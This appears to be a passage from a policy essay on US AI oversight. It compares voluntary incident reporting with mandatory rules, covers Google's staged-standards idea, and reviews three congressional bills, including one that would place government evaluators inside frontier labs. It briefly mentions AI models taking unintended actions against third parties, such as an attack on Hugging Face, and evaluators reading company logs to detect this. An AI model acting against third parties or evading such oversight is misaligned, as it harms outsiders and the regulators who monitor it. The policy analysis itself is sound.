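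There is better evidence that a legal minimum strengthens voluntary cooperation, but it comes from other industries. Companies that used the EPA's self-reporting policy later complied better with environmental law. These companies faced detailed rules and the threat of inspection. American nanomaterial makers, who had much lighter duties, mostly ignored the EPA's invitation to volunteer information.

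A short list of clearly defined events would reduce disputes over what counts, and limits on the use of volunteered information in lawsuits would reassure engineers. Congress included similar protections in its 2022 law on cyber incidents. The protections should not extend to the underlying conduct, though, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

Google has proposed reaching a minimum in stages, through a standards body that would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. During the voluntary stage, officials and companies could find out which questions produce useful answers, and drop the rest, before anyone faced a penalty. This would help because officials often don't know what to ask. But the compulsory stage could come very late, as EPA's nanomaterials rule did, or companies could use the early years to write weak standards. Setting a date in law would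 make a long delay less likely.

Congress is considering more direct measures. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI publication Transformer described three major proposals. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audits.

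The proposals differ in how they would oversee what happens inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which gives officials leverage at launch but does less to address the months of internal use beforehand. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would do much the same work as METR's team at Anthropic, but the company could not remove them, and they would report their findings directly to the government.

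The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This should encourage them to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it would make it more expensive to admit an attack that nobody else had noticed. The evaluators would therefore need access to the companies' logs to find such attacks without relying on the companies to report them.

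Trump would oppose any of these bills, as Duball notes that he continues to resist federal legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators might not enter the companies until mid-2028.
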